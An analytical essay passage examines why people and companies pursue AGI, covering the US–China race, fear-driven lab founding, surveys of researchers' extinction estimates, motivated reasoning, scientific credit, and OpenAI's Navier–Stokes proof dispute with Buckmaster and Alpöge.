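Governments also compete to lead in AI, and OpenAI's founders considered this early on. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018, and then to a "government project" at an unknown date.

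The Chinese plan was meant to help agriculture and manufacturing as well as security and surveillance, and it set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry by 2030. American policy also combines economic and security aims. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for "global AI dominance" for reasons that included economic competitiveness and national security. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that dominance was still the goal in March 2026, when the administration was starting to accept some regulation.

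Of these aims, security gives a state the strongest reason to race even if it would prefer not to. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analyzed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbors can't be sure that it won't attack, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less safe. AI makes this worse because the same model can run a factory or help plan a cyberattack, and a rival can't count models as easily as missiles. In the race model, a state that expects a rival to use AI to dominate it has an e close to 1, even without greed or personal hatred.

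Governments have sometimes put security ahead of business. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly because it said they would help China's military. Nvidia, the leading American maker of these chips, took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter after the government tightened the rules in April 2025. Nvidia's shareholders bore most of that cost, so the government sacrificed less than if it had paid the cost itself. But a government that cared mainly about American companies' income would not have imposed the restriction.

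The Trump administration later loosened limits on chip sales to China. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip there in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful one for 25%. Critics said the government was selling a security advantage. Officials argued that Chinese companies that relied on American chips would be slower to develop their own, which would make the sales a form of control as well.

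Companies have a reason to repeat the security argument whether or not they believe it, because a government that fears China is less likely to slow them down. In its 2024 post about its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI wrote that it is "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", although the dispute was between Americans over a Californian company. Musk's 2017 email about China is better evidence of real concern, because he sent it privately to people who already agreed to build AI. But he used that concern as a reason to change OpenAI's structure, and within two months he was asking for control of the new company.

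## Beliefs about AI as a reason to build it

Musk's argument about China, like the one that started OpenAI, was that someone we distrust will build this technology, so we had better build it first. Other people work on AGI because they expect it to end disease and poverty, or because they think each year of delay means more deaths. A few think machines ought to succeed us. Each of these beliefs gives people a reason besides pay to build AI, although most of the builders discussed here have also become very rich.

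### Building AI because others will

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Merchant recounts, and three months later he proposed building it.

In his May 25 email to Musk, which Internal Tech Emails prints in full, he had concluded that nobody could stop AI, so he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the world's top 50 or so researchers would join, and said the project would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

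Altman's plan came from fear of AI combined with the premise that AI was coming anyway. If that premise is true, refusing to build AI only leaves the work to somebody else, and the more frightening the technology is, the more it matters who builds it. Fear alone would not have led him to this plan, since many people who fear AI want less of it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

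The argument also depends on the new builder being more careful than the others, and the email contains little about that. If a nonprofit owns the technology instead of Google, that is a reason to trust the owner, but not to expect fewer accidents.

Anthropic makes the same argument with the missing premise filled in. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it calls its strategy "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. Some invented numbers show what the bet depends on. Suppose that a careless lab would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, and that only careless labs are in the race. A careful lab enters and has a 40% chance of finishing first. The risk falls from 30% to

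0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

But suppose the extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, so that the two risks rise to 15% and 40%. The total is then

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40% = 30%

and the careful lab has achieved nothing. The people making the bet therefore have to judge how much safer they are than their rivals and how much they speed up the race. It is hard to think of two questions on which a founder would be a less reliable judge.

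The history of the labs gives some reason to worry about the second question. According to Merchant, Hassabis first interested Musk in AI in 2012 by describing its dangers. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind, tried to stop its sale to Google, and then helped found OpenAI as a counterweight. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, reportedly over its partnership with Microsoft, and started Anthropic. Each time, distrust of the leading lab led to the creation of another leading lab. The AI Now Institute objects that talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable, since if one company doesn't build it another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The objection has some merit, because each lab founded on the belief that AI can't be stopped makes AI a little harder to stop.

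### The comparison with Leo Szilard

Amodei has compared his position to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The idea frightened Szilard, and in 1939 he asked other physicists to keep their results on uranium secret, but a French team published anyway. That summer he drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He later worked on the American bomb.

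Amodei's case is closely parallel, since he also tried cooperation first. In the 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei asked whether future competitors could be made to "cooperate as well," but within four years he was running a competitor himself.

Szilard is a troubling model, though, because his sincerity, which nobody doubts, helped get the bomb started but had no effect on how the government used it. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the reason for the project, but the work continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned of the finding. In July 1945 Szilard gathered about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not reach President Truman before Hiroshima.

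### Cures, wealth and the cost of delay

The hopeful beliefs are easier to confuse with advertising. When OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019, it said AGI would help with climate change, health care and education, and would give everyone "economic freedom to pursue what they find most fulfilling". In the same passage, which Merchant reprints, OpenAI said this would require a lot of capital.

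Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most detailed statement by a lab leader of the good AI could do. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could do 50 to 100 years' worth of biology in five to ten years, preventing or curing most infectious diseases and cancers. He is less confident about poverty, because he thinks governments and institutions limit economic growth in ways that intelligence can't easily fix. That caution is some evidence that the essay is more than a sales pitch.

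Amodei also has a personal reason to care about cures. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father died in 2006 of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. Amodei moved from physics into biology around that time, long before AI could have made him rich.

A story like that easily leads to the view that slowing technology kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

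The argument has force, because about 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths. A year's delay would then cost 20 million lives. But there are about 8.2 billion people alive, and

20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24%

so the delay would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, since most of the people who die in a given year are old. Andreessen can avoid this conclusion only by putting the risk near zero, and he does. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is a machine with no wants of its own.

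In the same essay, Andreessen sorts those who warn about AI into "Baptists", who are sincere, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules that Baptists demand. He suggests that anyone paid to spread alarm is probably a Bootlegger. By that standard, his own optimism is suspect too. Merchant reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, took part in a $300 million investment in OpenAI in 2023, backed the French lab Mistral in a $415 million round, and had invested in twenty AI startups. Andreessen may believe everything in the manifesto, but he can follow it without acting against his financial interests.

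### Machines as successors

A smaller group thinks people should not expect, or even want, to stay in charge. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name and later described them as "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it". That same year, he joined Keen Technologies, a startup that aims to build AGI.

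Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. The physicist Max Tegmark heard Page argue with Musk about it at a party. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page considered digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that Page accused Musk of being "speciesist". Page has not set this out in writing.

These statements are better evidence of sincerity than promises to cure cancer. Telling people that machines should replace them is a bad way to win customers, so someone who says it in public probably means it. There is much less evidence that people have made decisions because of this belief. Page's company spent years building AI into search and advertising, and a company whose leaders had no views on cosmic evolution would have done the same.

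### Evidence that the fear is sincere

Critics most often doubt that the fear is sincere, because they suspect the companies of using it to sell products or win favorable regulation. In reply, Alexander points to the record of Amodei's concern in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and to people who share the fear but have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio also began campaigning that year.

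LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and he is not worried. If owning an AI company made people issue warnings, we would expect him to be the one issuing them. Alexander slightly overstates how independent the other two are, because Hinton had worked at Google for about a decade. But Hinton gave up his job there so that he could speak, and Google gained nothing from it.

Former insiders have said much the same. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked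 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

Coxon's resignation thread is more useful evidence. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported the reverse. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. This is one person's testimony, but Coxon had worked at two of the labs, and the pattern he describes is hard to explain as marketing.

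### What surveys of researchers show

All these people chose to speak, so their statements don't show how common their fear is. Surveys can give a rough estimate. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In this survey, which Alexander cites, over half of the respondents, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. The survey also found that 72% thought research on AI safety should have a higher priority.

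Researchers who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer the surveys. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, describing the 2023 survey and saying that the others were very similar. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six venues, and 15% took part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also offered payment to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. It randomly assigned several wordings of the question about extinction, and each produced a median of 5% or 10%.

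In the most convincing check, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that number. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, as one would expect if company money were not the source of the fear.

However, the researchers disagreed with one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to one version of the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% in 2023 also varied with the question's wording, from 38% to 51%, so the "over half" figure for the following year is not a precise measurement.

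Another survey suggests that researchers are much less worried. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

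O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's team treats researchers as forecasters and focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. Both figures are right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited.

The results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. But the open-ended question may be more useful for studying motives, because people act on what worries them. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance but names something else as their main worry probably doesn't organize a career around that risk. The surveys show that the fear exists among people who don't profit from it, but not that it drives many of them, and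 they hardly cover the few hundred people who run the frontier labs.

### What an early date proves

The argument from early dates works well for Amodei, whose fear of AI came before there was any money in it. It is weaker for Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind over his objections. Merchant cites Musk's biographer, who thought Musk was jealous of Google's position in AI. Altman gave his warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, but he proposed a lab only three months later and was already in the business of starting companies.

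Even in Amodei's case, the early record covers only part of what he now believes. It shows that he feared superintelligence and hoped labs would cooperate. He concluded later, when he was in a position to lead such a company, that a careful company should compete at the frontier, and this is the belief that justifies Anthropic. He may simply have learned from seeing OpenAI's leadership pass over a plan for cooperation. But the 2013 transcript cannot show whether his position influenced a conclusion he reached years afterward.

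### The ideologies behind AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also say that belief drives the pursuit of AGI, but they regard the belief as the problem. They trace it to seven related movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by extending life indefinitely. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. According to Gebru and Torres, all seven movements hope for a technological utopia, which AGI is supposed to bring about.

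Gebru and Torres argue that this hope descends from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, along with prejudices about race, class and disability. They say the builders of AGI harm marginalized groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They would rather researchers built systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

Part of their evidence is a set of connections between people, ideas and money, some of them well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterward. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had spent years funding work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Beliefs probably influenced which labs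 got started, because the early money came from people who cared about AGI when most investors did not.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. One difficulty is that the label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, wants governments to stop superintelligence from being developed, while others with a similar background are building it. Torres accepts this, and in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* treats AI's boosters and doomers as two camps with common origins. That history may be correct, but if the same ideas lead one person to found a lab and another to call for a ban, they can't by themselves explain why anyone founded a lab.

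The ideas' roots in eugenics are even weaker evidence, because people can adopt an idea without sharing the prejudices of those who first held it, and often without knowing who they were. Globaia, an organization that has published a guide to the paper, notes that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies. The theory also doesn't explain Meta or Microsoft very well, since ordinary competition seems enough to explain their work on AI.

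Gebru's two criticisms of the industry are also in tension. She told Goodman that the warnings are a ploy, which would make the people issuing them cynics. The paper portrays them as closer to believers in a dangerous creed. Both could be true of different people, or of the same people at different times, but a reader persuaded by the paper should be less confident that the industry's talk of extinction is insincere.

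### AGI as a sales pitch

Merchant writes that many founders clearly believe in the risks of AI, but that whether they do is "immaterial" because the risks help sell the product either way. Warnings that AI could end the world make it sound powerful enough to replace a customer service department.

Merchant's main evidence is timing. OpenAI first put AGI at the center of its mission in April 2018, two months after announcing that Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. In February 2019 it told reporters that a text generator was too dangerous to release, which brought it more attention than anything since its launch. It announced its for-profit arm the next month, and put AGI in the headline of its announcement when Microsoft invested that July. Merchant also quotes a November 2015 email in which Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed" and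 suggested a separate, more technical version of the launch announcement for recruiting.

That email is good evidence that OpenAI's founders thought about how their mission would sound. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI was raising money, or preparing to, for most of this period, so almost anything it said about AGI would have fallen near a deal. The announcement of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, by far the largest deal in Merchant's own timeline, also doesn't fit the pattern, because it did not mention AGI. A fair test would compare how often OpenAI brought up AGI in the months around a deal with how often it did in other months.

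The AI Now Institute extends the argument to people who warn against AI, saying that their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourage adoption and an arms race with China. That suspicion was reasonable in 2025, although the part about flawed systems has become less persuasive as AI has improved. The effects of the warnings are also weak evidence of anyone's motives.

Belief may benefit a company most in recruiting. A researcher who thinks the work could save the world will accept less money, or will stay when a rival offers more, so even a cynical company would do well to hire believers and keep them believing. The sincerity of its employees is therefore weak evidence about why the company wants them.

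### Motivated reasoning

Founders who have persuaded themselves of what they want to believe are probably more common than either sincere or cynical ones. People tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach, and they don't experience this as dishonesty. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe just anything, but they search for arguments on the side they prefer and stop when they have enough.

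Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) showed in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* that knowing which side they were on changed how people read evidence, even when they were paid to be accurate. They gave pairs of people the same file about a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to agree on a settlement. They also paid participants for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. When people learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward.

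The order of events matters for AI founders, as it did in that experiment. Like the people who read the file first, Amodei formed his fear of superintelligence before he knew which side he would be on. But he and every other founder already had a great deal at stake when they judged how careful their own company is and whether it should keep racing. The fear is therefore the most trustworthy of their beliefs, and the least trustworthy is their conclusion that they in particular should build superintelligence.

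Outsiders could detect some of this bias by following how beliefs change as financial stakes change. Suppose that safety researchers and comparable academics both start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 20%. The safety researchers join a lab and receive stock, and two years later they say 12%, while the academics say 19%. The academics' change reflects the news that everyone has seen, so the stock, or something else about the job, accounts for the other

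(20 − 12) − (20 − 19) = 7 percentage points

Their estimates might have fallen because they learned good news that only insiders know. One could check by asking the same people again after they had sold their shares or left. If they had learned something reassuring, they should still say 12%. If their estimates went back up with no new evidence, the stock was probably responsible.

Nobody seems to have collected such data. The labs could easily do so by having staff record anonymous forecasts when they join, when their shares vest and when they leave. Founders could also write down in advance what would make them stop, including what they would do if their most dangerous competitor dropped out. Joseph Rotblat faced that situation in 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program, and he left the Manhattan Project. Almost all of his colleagues had joined for much the same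 reason as he had, but they stayed for other reasons.

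## Recognition and scientific curiosity

Rotblat asked his colleagues why they were staying on the bomb project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that the most common answer was plain scientific curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Many AI researchers also trained as scientists, and curiosity or the hope of credit might keep them working on AGI even if money and fear did not.

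### Credit and curiosity

Scientists usually give their results away and receive credit in return. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton explained why they fight so hard over who was first. A discovery belongs to a scientist only in the sense that other people know who made it. Someone who finds the same thing a month later may get almost no credit, so scientists have a reason to publish quickly. Credit leads to prizes and professorships, and to the freedom to choose one's next problem, which many scientists value more.

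Curiosity can motivate scientists even without the prospect of recognition. The physicist Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize in 1965, said the real prize was "the pleasure of finding the thing out". Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and refused both the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize and the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. But even Perelman cared about how credit was shared, and said the mathematician Richard Hamilton had contributed just as much as he had.

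Curiosity can give a researcher a reason to keep working on a problem that someone else has already solved, even when the desire for recognition no longer does. Most of the credit is gone, but the researcher can still enjoy working out the solution.

### How much pay scientists give up

The economist Scott Stern estimated what research freedom is worth in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Simply comparing salaries doesn't work, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Suppose two biologists each receive two offers:

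| | Job that allows publishing | Job that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger candidate | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Weaker candidate | $60,000 | $75,000 |

Both candidates received lower offers from the employer that allowed publishing, 18% lower for one and 20% lower for the other. But if the stronger candidate takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the other job, a salary survey will show the scientist who publishes earning $15,000 more, and the freedom to publish will seem to come with higher pay.

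Stern collected the offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before accepting a job, and compared each person's offers only with one another. Jobs that let them publish paid roughly a quarter less. This pay gap remained when he left out university jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

Scientists may value the freedom to publish at more than the pay discount Stern measured. He pointed out that a company can also gain when its staff publish, because they hear about other people's discoveries sooner, and it may share that gain through higher pay. The discount is what remains after any such increase. We can't tell how much of it reflects a desire for credit and how much reflects curiosity, because employers that allow publishing often let scientists choose their own problems too.

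Later work found that scientists differ a great deal in how much recognition and curiosity motivate them. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) surveyed more than 400 PhD students in science and engineering about their desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. Students who preferred to work in industry had less of this "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources.

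For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some said they would need none. Other things being equal, those who saw publications mainly as a way to get better jobs wanted less extra pay than those who wanted to advance knowledge. So scientists' apparent taste for science is partly an interest in their future salaries.

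Companies can benefit when their scientists are motivated by more than money or recognition. In *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance*, Sam Arts and Reinhilde Veugelers matched a survey of industrial scientists with their patents. Scientists motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and influential patents.

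### Do these findings apply to AI researchers?

Nobody seems to have repeated Stern's study with offers from frontier labs, where pay can be a hundred times higher. On the logarithmic scale, giving up a quarter of one's pay is the same loss, about 0.29, at any salary, so a researcher earning $10 million might give up $2.5 million a year to publish. But if publishing is worth a fixed $25,000 a year, it would hardly affect a choice between offers in the millions. The biologists' salaries were too similar to show which assumption is more accurate.

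Credit for research is also worth more money in AI than it was in biology. Deitke had won an outstanding paper award at a leading AI conference before Meta offered him about $250 million. A young researcher might reasonably take a low salary to be able to publish, solely because publishing could lead to much higher pay later.

The need for compute complicates the comparison further. A biologist who wanted freedom could find it at a university, but a researcher who is curious about what the largest models can do usually has to join a company that has one, and may have to keep quiet about the results. Someone who accepts those terms gives up recognition to satisfy their curiosity and gets rich as a side effect, so the move doesn't show that money was their main motive.

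### Limits on publication

AI companies have long treated publishing as a way to hire people. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" once AI got closer. Musk agreed. Apple's secrecy put off academics, and in December 2016 its new head of AI research announced that staff could publish.

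The companies became more secretive as the research became more valuable. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Some researchers had left because of the limits, and a former employee called being unable to publish a "career killer".

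DeepMind evidently knew that its researchers wanted to publish, and accepted losing some of them. But limits on publishing don't drive most researchers away. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research but little about how it trains Claude, and it still had the best retention in the 2025 figures. This may be partly because researchers at a lab know who did what, so they can have a high reputation among the people who matter most to them without publishing.

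### Hassabis and the sale to Google

Hassabis's career fits a scientific motive better than any other lab leader's. He was a chess prodigy and a game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million, after Hassabis reportedly turned down a higher offer from Facebook. He has said he would rather help solve intelligence than spend his career building a huge business, and Google's money and compute let him do so.

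VandeHei, summarizing Roose, says Hassabis expected scientists and global leaders to govern the lab that built modern AI and to show the technology to the public only after it had solved big problems. He also doubted that simply making language models bigger would work as well as Altman and Amodei thought. In this account, the sale to Google "suffocated" him, and he is now trying to recover his "magic and glory" in a race he never wanted.

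This is one journalist's summary of another's interpretation, and "glory" suggests that Hassabis wants credit as well as knowledge. His choice of problems is more direct evidence. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, Hassabis put a team on protein folding, which biologists had worked on for fifty years and which had little to do with Google's business. DeepMind later gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. But Hassabis also founded a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, to use the technology commercially.

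Hassabis had much less choice about Gemini than about AlphaFold. Google merged its two AI laboratories under him in its rush to answer ChatGPT. He still has his job and a Nobel Prize, but he has lost the slow scientific project that Roose says he had in mind.

### Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023, had more freedom because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the lab. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that year that curiosity about what AI could do was driving the work, and that a commercial reason would be hard to find because basic research pays so badly. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and giving its models away. He said engineers felt a sense of achievement when others followed their work, and that sharing work earned a company respect, which also attracted talent.

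Liang said this before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when he had less reason to cultivate a public image, though he was recruiting. What DeepSeek did was consistent with what he said. It released the weights of its R1 model (the numbers that make the model work), so anyone could run it without paying DeepSeek, and it described the training in a paper featured on the cover of *Nature*.

Giving models away also has a commercial explanation, since a lab that is behind often does it to win users and weaken the leaders, as Meta did. Liang's statements are believable, but he was already rich and did not yet need anyone else's money, so he was free to follow his curiosity.

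### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, a quarrel over mathematics involved both scientific credit and company rivalry. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The related Euler equations describe fluids without friction.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on such problems, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They were still making the proof readable when word of it got out.

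OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on September 1 the company heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Four days later, about 10,000 AI agents had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth external force can blow up.

Both sides agree that they then talked, but they disagree about what was said. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. He says that when he told Bubeck he might go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from the pair, and whether their private work in Codex,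 OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part.

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply that he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he made after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. His first message to Alpöge had offered the pair "all the academic accolades".

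OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### Personal credit, prestige or sales

Personal credit seems to have mattered least at OpenAI. If Bubeck's message was sincere, he was ready to give away the honor mathematicians want most, although he wrote it believing the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. He also says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so its members had little claim to personal credit for the mathematics.

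OpenAI was more curious about how its model compared with a rival's than about fluids. It tried every open Millennium problem and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only when success on the Euler equations made that look most promising. The rumor that Anthropic's models had already succeeded prompted the effort. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote.

The two men's accounts of the calls differ on which paper Bubeck meant, but in both he objected to Alpöge because of Alpöge's employer. That objection would be odd if only personal credit were at stake. However, Bubeck had another reason for caution, since he was considering giving the pair access to OpenAI's internal model and Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI was willing to give up authorship and the prize, but none of its reported offers would have hidden that its model had found the proof. Hiding this would have been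 dishonest, so the offers are only modest evidence of a wish for prestige.

The prize money can't explain the effort, because OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million and had spent several times as much. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates in his blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents' output would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. He thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model. Customers could not yet buy that model, so immediate sales are an unlikely motive. But a famous proof may impress future customers, recruits and the investors OpenAI will need when it goes public. OpenAI's own explanation was that the world should know how fast AI is progressing. Prestige would serve all of these purposes, and we can't tell from this episode which mattered most.

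Within days, twenty-five Fields medalists objected to this use of mathematics. In a statement described in Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, they said that mathematicians want human understanding as well as solved problems, and that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers that understanding.

Buckmaster and Alpöge behaved more like Merton's scientists. They rushed out their results about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers was "AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Yet Buckmaster turned down the chance to be lead author on a Millennium solution, and he publicly gave much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both teams relied on. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told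 the magazine, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### How large a decision recognition can change

The Navier–Stokes project was a small decision for OpenAI. At its rate of spending that quarter, the company spent $15 million in a little over an hour and a half. A wish for prestige strong enough to start this project might not affect a choice involving billions.

Credit and curiosity help explain why researchers choose one lab over another, and why Hassabis worked on proteins, but they did not stop Google from racing to release a chatbot or DeepMind from restricting papers that might help competitors. DeepSeek is the main exception, because Liang's interest in research and desire for respect apparently shaped what a whole company did with its most valuable product. He could act on those motives because he had already made his money elsewhere.

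Personal credit may also become a weaker reward as AI does more of the research. OpenAI staff chose the problems and passed useful ideas between groups of agents, but the agents found the proof. When a discovery has no obvious human author, much of the recognition goes to the company that owns the model, which gives researchers who want a share of it another reason to work there.

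## Decisions in which the motives pointed different ways

Curiosity, prestige and future sales all gave OpenAI a reason to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem, so we can't tell from the attempt which mattered most. We learn more from decisions in which different motives would lead to different choices. AI companies faced several of these in 2026, and for each we can ask what a company would have done if it cared only about profit, only about control or only about its beliefs. Recognition is harder to test this way, because a company can usually find people who will admire either choice.

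### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 the department wanted its suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop them and threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would discourage other military contractors from using Claude. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

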